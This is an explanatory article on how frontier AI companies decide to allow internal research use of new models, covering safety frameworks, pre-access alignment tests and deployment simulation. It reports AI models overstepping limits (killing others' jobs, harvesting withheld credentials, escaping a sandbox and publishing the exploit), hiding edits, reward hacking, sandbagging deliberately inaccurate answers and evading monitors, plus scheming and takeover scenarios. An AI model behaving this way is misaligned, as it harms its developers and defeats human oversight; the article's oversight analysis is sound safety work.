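# How frontier AI developers decide whether a new model may be used in their own research and development

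## What internal use is and why it needs its own decision

Companies that build frontier models (AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time) usually start using a new model internally before anyone outside the company has access. Staff use it to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. The decision whether to allow internal use, and on what terms, is separate from the decision to release a product. It often comes weeks or months earlier, it involves different risks, and outsiders see much less of how companies make it.

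### From training run to release

Developers first train a model to predict text, using software that adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. During this long training run, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is already a working model that anyone with the right permissions can load and give a task. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, operates software tools and refuses certain requests. Developers also keep variants, such as a "helpful-only" model that answers harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. Safety teams use it to find out what the assistant could do for someone who got past its refusals.

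No technical barrier separates testing a checkpoint from using it for work. Unless the company has a rule against it, one team can use a checkpoint to rewrite its code the day after another team tests it.

How long developers use a model internally before releasing it varies a good deal. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before launch, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research. For GPT-5, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues found only that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access for three weeks before release, so it is unknown how long OpenAI's staff used it (*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Some models may never be released. In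 August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Internal use means making a model available for real work inside the company that built it, beyond testing the model itself. Research use is internal use in which the model helps design, train, test or run other AI models.

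Published definitions of internal use differ on whether it includes models that have also been released. Stix and colleagues counted only systems that are available exclusively to the developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, rejected that limit and counted any model that performs tasks that materially shape the company's research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can also buy it. Delaney and colleagues included released models, but only where the internal version has more capability, more access or fewer filters. A company that reviewed only its unreleased models would overlook a public model that its engineers run with the filters off and with permission to change training code.

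Most research use is routine. An engineer asks for a faster way to load training data, the model edits the code, and a colleague reviews the change. A researcher has the model launch a batch of small training runs with different settings, read the results and suggest the next batch. A model monitors a large training run overnight and flags a fault. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's disclosure that its research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Axios reported that the main uses of Model 2 at Anthropic were coding, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools) and generating data.

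How much a person delegates to a model matters as much as the task. Stix and colleagues distinguish light professional help, work support (where a person or another model acts on the output) and the "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions across a whole project. The same model can fill all three roles in the same week, and the consequences if it goes wrong are very different in each.

### How it differs from public release

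The most obvious difference between public and internal use is access. Members of the public use a model through an app or a programming interface, and it can access only what they connect to it. Inside the company, the model may read proprietary code, write to the shared codebase and start jobs on the computing clusters where the next model is being trained. Stix and colleagues sorted these permissions into access, write and execute, and noted that without deliberate limits they could extend to the model's own weights and the systems that monitor it. They also acknowledged that no public evidence showed which permissions internal models had. A year later, Delaney and colleagues wrote that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, weights and security controls, but they were describing internal models in general, not any one company's.

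Misuse safeguards are often weaker for internal use, partly for the good reason that testers need models that do not refuse. The danger is that an exemption spreads beyond its intended use. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described a flag meant only for internal use that switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges with its models. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted those people. The lack of logs was arguably worse than the lack of blocking, because a company with records can discover later that it opened a model too widely, whereas here someone would have had to go back through the raw transcripts.

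Release also exposes a model to public criticism. Customers complain, researchers publish its failures, and companies often fix the ones that become embarrassing. Internal deployment weakens this pressure. Companies spend on product safety partly to protect their reputation, as Stix and colleagues observe, and outsiders don't form opinions of a model they have never encountered. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that internal deployment removes the pressure entirely, which is probably too strong, because employees can object and some developers let outside evaluators in.

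The last difference is specific to research use. A bad answer to a customer mostly harms that customer, but if a model writes a flawed grading program for the next training run, the flaw can end up in the next model's behaviour. Delaney and colleagues say flaws can also spread through synthetic training data, the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error, tests, training code, and the AI graders that score a new model's answers. They warn that such harm could compound over generations of models and be hard to detect. Kwon and Casper make the same point in terms of policy, calling internal deployment "upstream" of release because what a company does with today's internal model determines which products exist later, and when.

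### The two risks in Apollo's primer

Stix and colleagues concentrated on two scenarios. The first is loss of control, in which training leaves a model with goals its developers did not intend (misalignment), and the model is capable enough to pursue them covertly while appearing to cooperate (scheming). The company sees only good work, so it gives the model larger parts of the research and the computing power and permissions to do them. The model can then alter the training of its successors, weaken the monitoring or sabotage the safety research that might have exposed it. Each successor takes over more of the research, which becomes harder for people to check.

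Their worked example is a system with the broad mission of improving AI research. It cuts the cost of training threefold, earns more autonomy, and then runs into lengthy reviews and people who want to change its objective. A system that pursues its mission single-mindedly treats these as obstacles. Each time it gets around one and succeeds, training reinforces the habit, so the habit can develop without any malice.

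The primer includes a rough calculation of how fast such a loop could run. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year. If an internal model raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9, a year of ordinary progress takes half a year, because 9^0.5 = 3. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, though strictly the yearly factor triples and the speed only doubles. Tripling the speed would mean a yearly factor of 27, and a year's progress would take four months. The calculation assumes the speed-up, so it is not evidence that any model can deliver it.

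In 2025 there was little evidence for the scenario as a whole. Researchers had seen what the primer calls incompetent scheming in controlled experiments, and the rest was extrapolation. Since then, developers have begun to write the scenario into their own documents. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic took as its threat model an AI that has powerful access inside an organisation and tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. This doesn't make the scenario likely, but it does mean that the company thinks it should argue against it in writing.

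The second scenario does not require a misaligned model. A company whose models do most of its research could pull far ahead without outsiders noticing, because gains from better software require no new data centres that outsiders could count. Whoever controls the models would then hold economic and strategic power without the checks that bind a government. In the extreme case that Stix and colleagues discuss, a small group uses this power to carry out a coup. This scenario is more speculative than the first. It is also hard for a company's internal review to address, since the body that gives approval belongs to the organisation that would gain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) surveys twelve companies' safety policies and lists the dangers each one covers. The list includes weapons, cyberattacks, automated research and loss of control, but not power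 in the hands of the developer. The closest match in later work is the "insider threat" in Delaney and colleagues' guide, which concerns a rogue employee or contractor and mostly leaves out the company's leadership.

### Why companies use models early

Outside analysts tend to attribute early internal use to money and competition. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are a frontier company's scarcest labour, so a model that does part of their work may be worth more to the company if used internally than if sold. Keeping the model internal also prevents rivals from examining it. Companies describe the practice in more neutral terms. Anthropic told Axios that, as part of its standard research process, it trains and evaluates many exploratory models that it does not intend to release. It also wrote in its risk report that Model 2 brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks.

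There is also a serious safety reason to use a model internally before release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's experience with a model that works alone for long periods. Limited, monitored use by staff revealed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI could pause access and build new tests before customers were exposed to anything similar. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

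This argument is persuasive up to a point. If real work exposes failures that tests miss, then clean results from tests run before staff get access cannot show that the model is safe to use for real work, and the first weeks of use are partly an experiment on the company's own systems. The argument therefore supports early use only where that use is limited and someone is watching who can stop it. It does not support giving everyone a new checkpoint on the first day.

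### Safety policies built around release

The policies that might have governed internal use were developed for a different event. In 2023 METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on severe risks, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one.

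Most of them work roughly the same way. The company sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests its models against them. If a model comes close to a threshold, the company must protect the weights better against theft and add safeguards before deployment, or hold the model back. In practice, "deployment" mostly meant release to the public.

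In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR criticized this arrangement and said its own earlier work also needed to change. It argued that a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can act on goals nobody intended. A test just before release comes too late for all three, though it makes sense for cars and children's toys, where the danger falls on the buyer. METR asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, monitor internal use, publish how they would decide, and keep testing before release.

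Many frameworks already provided for tests during training, and securing the weights protects against theft, so the criticism is less fair on those points. The frameworks offered less protection against the other two dangers, which arise from what staff and models do with a model once they have access to it.

Apollo's primer, published in April 2025, developed this complaint into specific proposals. Stix and colleagues wanted companies to extend their frameworks to internal deployment, test for scheming before internal use begins, and give staff different levels of access. They also proposed a new internal board to supervise the decisions and a new technical team to carry them out, and called for disclosure to selected government agencies and joint emergency plans. As precedent, they cited other dangerous industries, where rules on pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides cover laboratory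 handling well before anything reaches a market.

By the end of the year, the frameworks had changed unevenly. According to METR's December survey, OpenAI's policy covered significant agents "deployed only internally" if they substantially advanced the frontier of capability. Google DeepMind's policy still tied the first full risk assessment of a new model to its first external deployment, according to the same survey.

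### The steps of the decision

Companies have published enough since then to establish a rough order of events, but real cases don't always follow it. Staff may already be using an earlier checkpoint while training continues, and a company may return a model to testing after a failure in use, as OpenAI did.

1. Something triggers a review, such as a new checkpoint that is clearly stronger than the last, or a proposal to give an existing model new work or wider permissions.
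2. Testers examine the model's behaviour before staff get access. This is the alignment assessment, which asks whether the model acts as its developers intend, including when it could gain by doing otherwise.
3. Researchers measure how much AI research the model can do, and compare the result with the company's thresholds.
4. The company sets out in writing how large it thinks the risk is, given the model's abilities and the safeguards, and a named person or committee accepts or rejects that judgement.
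5. Use begins on a small scale, with few people or few permissions. Some companies add a waiting period, a fixed time in which the model may not work on its successors.
6. People and automated monitors watch what the model does, and the company narrows or withdraws its approval if something goes wrong.
7. Outside assessors check the evidence, in some cases from a desk inside the company.
8. The company reports to regulators and the public, partly because the law in California and New York now obliges it to.

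## Deciding which models and uses need a review

No company has enough testers to study every checkpoint and every use of it in depth, so each needs a rule for which models and uses get a full review. Later steps cannot make up for a poor rule, because the tests, the sign-off and the early limits apply only to models that enter the process.

### What can set off a review

The simplest rule is to review every checkpoint before anyone uses it for work. This avoids arguments about which models qualify, but it is likely to make the tests worse. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's original three-month schedule for comprehensive assessments forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Anthropic (2026) also admitted that one round of tests ran three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for eliciting a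 model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval to six months.

Inexpensive automated tests let developers check more models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model within scope goes through automated tests. If the scores leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks by human experts. Similarly, under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff check after a round of later training whether the model has become materially more capable, and they may run light versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

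A company can instead require a review when a model's capability jumps. The size of the jump isn't known until someone tests the model, so the rule needs a stand-in that staff can measure beforehand. Anthropic used "effective compute", which combines the computing power spent on training with gains in the efficiency of the methods. It called for a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. In an example from the policy, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months (9^0.63 ≈ 4), so the six-month limit would usually come first. The current version of the policy has no such number.

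Planned scale is easier to measure, and it affects the danger somewhat, since a model running in thousands of sessions has more chances to do harm than one that a few people are trying out. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity, the lower of its two thresholds. But a small deployment could also be very dangerous, such as a single agent with permission to change the training code.

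Sorting by kind of use deals with that case, because it separates chat from agents with system access and from research use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) offers a good argument for this approach. Anthropic thought catastrophic sabotage would be very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex work and people were heavily involved in reviewing that work. It considered such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. These situations differ both in the models and in how people use them, and a rule about models alone covers only the first difference. The drawback of sorting by use is that someone has to notice when a use changes, and engineers rarely file a request when they begin to trust a tool a little more.

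Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A threshold links the review to a particular danger and lets the company choose safeguards in advance. However, the company cannot use a threshold to decide which models to test, because it has to test a model to learn whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the answer is often unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6, then its strongest public model, had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out had become difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. For that reason, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

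OpenAI has tightened its rules for using a model before confirming the model's risk rating. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its model Astra might have reached Critical, the higher threshold, in cybersecurity. The company then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. If it had waited for confirmation, the weaker rule would have stayed in place for more than three extra weeks.

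### The wording of four frameworks

The four companies' texts combine these triggers differently. Only Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, commits the company to a regular assessment devoted to internal use.

| Company and version | Internal use in scope | What sets off the duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Internal models with misalignment or automated-research risks that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier risk report; at a minimum, any model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Anthropic's own determination | Cover the model in the next risk report, due every three to six months; publish a separate analysis within 30 days if the risks significantly exceed those of all models it has publicly analysed |
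| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Agents "deployed only internally" that substantially advance the frontier; existing models under significantly changed conditions; selected checkpoints | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses | Test before deployment and report the results to an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | "High-risk" internal deployments | The model has reached a listed level of ability in AI research, or in stealth and situational awareness | Review the remaining risk before the deployment |
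| Meta, version 2 | Internal use of frontier models | A regular cycle, with faster updates after an unprecedentedly rapid rise in capability | Assess catastrophic risk and, "as appropriate", send the authorities a summary |

Anthropic's clause sets what the company must publish and when. It does not require a review before staff get a model, although Anthropic has carried out such reviews. The 30 days run from when the company determines that a model poses significantly greater risk, which can be well after the first day of use. The clause is guaranteed to cover only models doing research that is both large in scale and fully autonomous, so a thousand agents whose work people spot-check would not automatically qualify.

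OpenAI's written policy has the broadest trigger of the four, and it applies before deployment. The policy is weaker on what must happen once a model crosses a threshold. For a model rated High in AI self-improvement, the ability most relevant to research use, OpenAI lists only stronger security controls as the specific safeguard. By contrast, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers a requirement for misalignment safeguards inside the company. OpenAI does list a report on such safeguards as a possible response when a highly capable model can also act alone for long periods.

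OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a narrower scope. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it applies to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's practice may have moved beyond both documents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own alignment tests and monitoring. OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework.

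Google DeepMind's framework requires it to review high-risk internal deployments once a model has reached one of the relevant levels, but the first full assessment of a new model is still due only before external deployment. Staff could therefore use a model internally for months before the assessment that would show whether it needs that review. Google DeepMind writes that it manages risk throughout development, on various checkpoints and "as appropriate", and that it may judge research ability from its own rate of progress. In practice it may well identify a model that needs review, but the framework sets no deadline for doing so.

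In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it was extending its safety reviews to "large-scale internal deployments" of models with advanced research abilities. Version 3.1 of its framework changed "large-scale" to "high-risk", which can now cover a single agent with dangerous permissions. The change also gives the company more discretion, because outsiders can in principle count sessions or users but cannot check a judgement about risk. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update but criticised its continued reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. For misuse, such as help with weapons, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only for external use, and considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its own staff.

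Meta's text can be read as requiring a review before internal use, or only before use outside the company. Meta lists internal deployment among the types of deployment that staff must plan for, and it assesses the remaining risk "before deployment", which taken literally includes internal use. But the reports it promises to publish accompany closed or open releases, and the preliminary assessment it promises before a limited trial concerns trials on users of its products. The regular internal-use assessment will cover models that staff are already using, but the clause does not specify how often it takes place.

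### Mythos Preview and the February risk report

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published its first risk report, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect, and its staff got access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview after a short alignment review. Version 3.0 required a risk report to cover every public model, but to cover an internal model only when Anthropic determined that the model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

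The report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described as its most capable model and the one its staff used most. The public version did not discuss Mythos Preview. When the system card for Mythos Preview later disclosed the date of internal access, critics asked whether the report should have covered it, and some asked whether the internal release would have breached the previous version of the policy.

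The critics had a reasonable case. Anthropic had written in the report that it considered all its models, "including those we run only internally". It also acknowledged in the system card that it had seen very significant progress in capability while Mythos Preview was still in training, so it had good reason to expect the model to be stronger than Opus 4.6.

In Anthropic's defence, a more capable model is not necessarily a riskier one, and the clause depended on what the company had determined. It may not have determined anything by the first day of internal use. One critic pointed out that if Anthropic had wanted to keep the model out of the report, it could have waited until 25 February to give staff access. The public record does not show whether the report or the access came first on the first day of internal use.

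Anthropic does not appear to have answered the question directly. It published a risk update on Mythos Preview in April and has since changed the rules. Since July, a risk report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would allow thorough reports without last-minute additions, and did not mention the dispute. The new rule would clearly allow it to leave out a model in Mythos Preview's position by choosing a coverage date before 24 February. The model would then be covered only if it fell under the rule on separate analyses. Under that rule, if Anthropic had determined on the first day that Mythos Preview posed significantly greater risks, an analysis would have been due by 26 March, nearly two weeks before it announced the model. The next risk report must also discuss whether decisions to use such models internally between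 reports still appear reasonable.

Outsiders probably cannot determine whether Anthropic broke its own rule, because the rule depends on an internal judgement with no published date. The practical objection is stronger. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible", partly because Opus 4.6 was unreliable on complex tasks and had limited ability in long software projects. On the day it published that argument, its staff began using a model to which the reasoning probably applied less well.

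### How a trigger can miss a model

A rule that compares each version only with the one before misses large gains that build up over small updates. If a company reviews a model only when its score on some measure of ability rises by more than 20%, five updates of 15% each would double the score (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01) without a review. If staff instead compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, the second update triggers a review because the total gain is 32%. Google DeepMind uses this kind of fixed comparison for later versions of a model, but repeats the full assessment only if it also believes the gain could undermine its earlier justification.

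Anthropic compares new models with those in earlier risk reports. This baseline also stays fixed between reports, but it rises whenever a report includes a stronger public model. An internal model that is always a little ahead of the newest public one might therefore never be "significantly" ahead of it. OpenAI's policy has a different weakness, because it lists incremental updates as covered when they bring "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. A large but expected increase is covered only if it meets the general test, which is whether the model might plausibly reach a new threshold.

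New tools or permissions can make an old model more dangerous even though its weights stay the same. Anthropic had a similar problem when it switched off the filters on its contractor platforms, which changed a setting but involved no new model. OpenAI covers significant changes in deployment conditions, but its examples are fine-tuning, the release of weights and new features, which are mostly product decisions. Meta is more specific about tools. It names code execution and agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps) as changes that can call for a new report, but that clause concerns models it has already released. An engineer who gives an internal agent write access to the training code changes the risk at least as much as many product launches do, and the company will notice only if the permission system triggers a review.

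Research use can also start as testing. A team might ask a new checkpoint to speed up some training code, only to measure how well it does. If the new code is faster, an engineer might keep it. Nobody decided to deploy the checkpoint, but it has now helped build another model.

OpenAI found a similar gap in its monitoring. Before the summer of 2026, it mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had tools. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused runs on its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable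 as its model Sol. The rule covers both tests and jobs, so staff do not need to decide which one they are running.

In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would trigger a review earlier, during training, before there is a finished model to test or use. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

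## Testing behaviour before staff get access

Until February 2026, Anthropic had no separate step for testing how a new model behaved before staff connected it to real systems. Staff could use a checkpoint as soon as the company judged it ready from the tests it ran during training, and early versions could go straight into coding agents that act on internal systems. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company added a 24-hour alignment test, and it later published an account of what the test missed.

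### Anthropic's 24-hour test

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model improved so much during training that Anthropic worried about the damage a misaligned version could do inside the company's infrastructure. Staff got access on 24 February, so the behaviour test before access must have begun by 23 February.

For those 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, and let only a small group test it. Earlier models had gone into these tools without such a pause. Some of the tools ran in "auto mode", where a classifier checks the agent's actions so a person doesn't have to approve each one.

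People from the alignment, interpretability and security teams took part (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model). They ran about a dozen quick tests in parallel, including these:

- An automated audit, in which an AI auditor invents situations and plays the user while the team looks for misconduct. The team also tested a "steered" variant of the model, whose internal activity researchers had altered to suppress its awareness of being tested.
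- A replay of a week of real prompts from internal coding agents, with software checking the results afterwards.
- Attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, the master secrets that protect other keys.
- A review of its recent behaviour in the practice environments used for training.
- Tests of its ability to evade safeguards.
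- Checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.
- Measurements of how much it could reason in a single forward pass, which is one run of computation through the network, with no written working.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before lifting the block.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even when the specialists pressed it. In one test, it told the user about a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) instead of following it.

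Other results were less reassuring. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a covert side task without a monitor flagging it. It could also reason more in a single pass, so it could more plausibly plan something without the plan appearing in its written reasoning. It sometimes misrepresented its work, claiming steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic thought the model's competence made such behaviour harder to spot, though still detectable.

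These results made it defensible to give staff access. Anthropic called the exercise a coarse "go/no-go check", but the system card does not specify a result that would have meant no-go. The improvement in covert side tasks and silent reasoning also made the reassuring results a little less reliable, since some of them depended on monitors and on reading what the model wrote.

Anthropic later reviewed the exercise and listed several weaknesses. The team should have rehearsed on an even earlier checkpoint to sort out technical problems. More seriously, it had not pushed the model hard enough in long agentic sessions, which were the team's main concern. The AI auditor has difficulty simulating very long sessions, and the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes many sessions. Because only a few people could use the model, the testing was less varied than ordinary use by staff. With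 only 24 hours, they tended to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

### What staff use revealed

The most worrying behaviour appeared after the test, while staff were using early versions under monitoring. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions before the final one.

When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results, it shut down all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it on a public page against the employee's wishes. In several cases, the model searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and source control.

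On rare occasions the model also tried to hide what it had done. In one case, it found a way to edit files without permission, then took steps to keep the changes out of the project's history. In another, it came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method. It then worked out an answer itself and reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate.

In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. The computer was separate from the systems that held the model's weights, and the model did not show that it could reach those systems.

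Anthropic is fairly confident that the model had no hidden goal of its own and was trying, by unacceptable means, to finish the tasks people had given it. If so, the February team's main finding was correct. The team had looked hardest for a model working against the company, but the incidents came from one that was reckless in doing what the company wanted.

Anthropic had some warning during training. In February it rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's training because of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic knew about reward hacking in training when it gave staff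 access to the model, but said it was unclear how the behaviour would carry over to real work.

The final alignment assessment was much larger than the 24-hour test. Staff generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts for targeted tests and read hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand, and the work took many hundreds of hours of expert time. By almost every measure, the final model was the best aligned that Anthropic had trained. It showed less than half as much deception-related behaviour as Claude Opus 4.6. But when outside testers gave it a transcript in which it was already sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. Early versions also acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when Andon Labs, an outside testing company, told them to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting.

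The model was well behaved but still caused alarming incidents. Anthropic points out that even its early versions looked safer than Opus 4.6 in every test that isolated the model's choices. The added risk came from their greater ability and the new kinds of work that staff gave them. Tests of behaviour can measure how often a model makes bad choices, but the damage also depends on what the model can do and access.

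### How the review had changed by August 2026

In April Anthropic promised to repeat the test for future models. It also said it was investing in rehearsals and in more tests inside the tools staff use. The improvised February test appears to have become a regular procedure by August 2026, when Anthropic's risk report included a section headed "Pre-internal-deployment review process".

Anthropic had meanwhile tried to fix some of the causes of bad behaviour in training. By spring it was producing practice environments faster than it could check them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in the production mix for faults such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Anthropic admitted that some flawed environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers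 had dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm.

Testing can itself be dangerous. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfigured test environment at an outside company had given them internet access. This matters for pre-use review because any realistic test gives tools to a model that nobody has cleared yet.

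Anthropic briefly paused its internal cybersecurity evaluations and added protections. If a model tries to break out of a test environment, a classifier now blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its outside testers to let each model probe the sandbox (the isolated computer used for the test) for weaknesses, under close supervision, before the evaluation begins. Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around its limits.

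In August the company also published some evidence on whether its tests can detect a badly trained model. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real practice environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating, then tested it in simulated scenarios modelled partly on that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated company and third-party systems, and tampered with its own reward function. The researchers also ran the cybersecurity simulations on a version of the model from before this training and on several public Claude models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

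The experiment is useful because a clean result means little if a bad model would also have passed. However, this model had a strong and general tendency to cheat, which is much easier to find than the rare lapses that the February test missed in a model that usually behaved well.

### OpenAI's tests and deployment simulation

OpenAI has its own alignment tests for internal deployment. *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups the company's methods under three headings. Static evaluations use fixed sets of test cases to measure known risks. The company also studies how models behave in training, in internal use and in simulated deployments. Finally, in adversarial audits, testers try to make the model fail.

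Developers must decide whether staff can use a new model before there is any internal use to monitor. Static evaluations can inform that decision, but they only find problems that someone thought to test for. When staff used OpenAI's long-running model, it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. Simulated deployment is meant to find some of the problems that these evaluations miss by testing a new model on work that people have really done.

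OpenAI announced the method in a June post, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the technical details. Researchers take recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. If 20 in 100,000 replies contain a given fault, the researchers forecast the same rate in real use. After release, they check the forecast by running the same count on real conversations.

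Researchers tested a method for forecasting misbehaviour rates on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

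Some forecasts were much worse. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that with a perfect environment the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests the method can improve, but a company that uses it today has to allow for the larger errors.

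The method was better at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In one comparison, limited to kinds whose rates had changed at least 1.5-fold, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, was correct in 7 of 13.

Williams and colleagues also tested a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Its advantage was in the categories that changed a lot, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11, but a company deciding in advance doesn't know which categories those will be. OpenAI also acknowledged that when the simulation predicts a large rise, occasional big errors make it hard to tell a real change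 from an artefact.

To test a model for internal use, the researchers had to simulate coding agents, which is harder than simulating chat. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an untested model make them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another language model make up the results of the tool calls. To keep the results realistic, they gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from the time of that session, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

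To forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave, researchers used about 120,000 of OpenAI employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.4. A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After extra material was added, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories.

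This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic for familiar work, but weaker evidence that it is realistic for a model much stronger than the last one. The replay starts from a situation the older model reached, on a task that someone considered suitable for that model. Staff will probably give a stronger model harder tasks and let it work alone for longer, as happened with Mythos Preview. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to such a step change. The same limitation applies to Anthropic's replay of a week of coding prompts.

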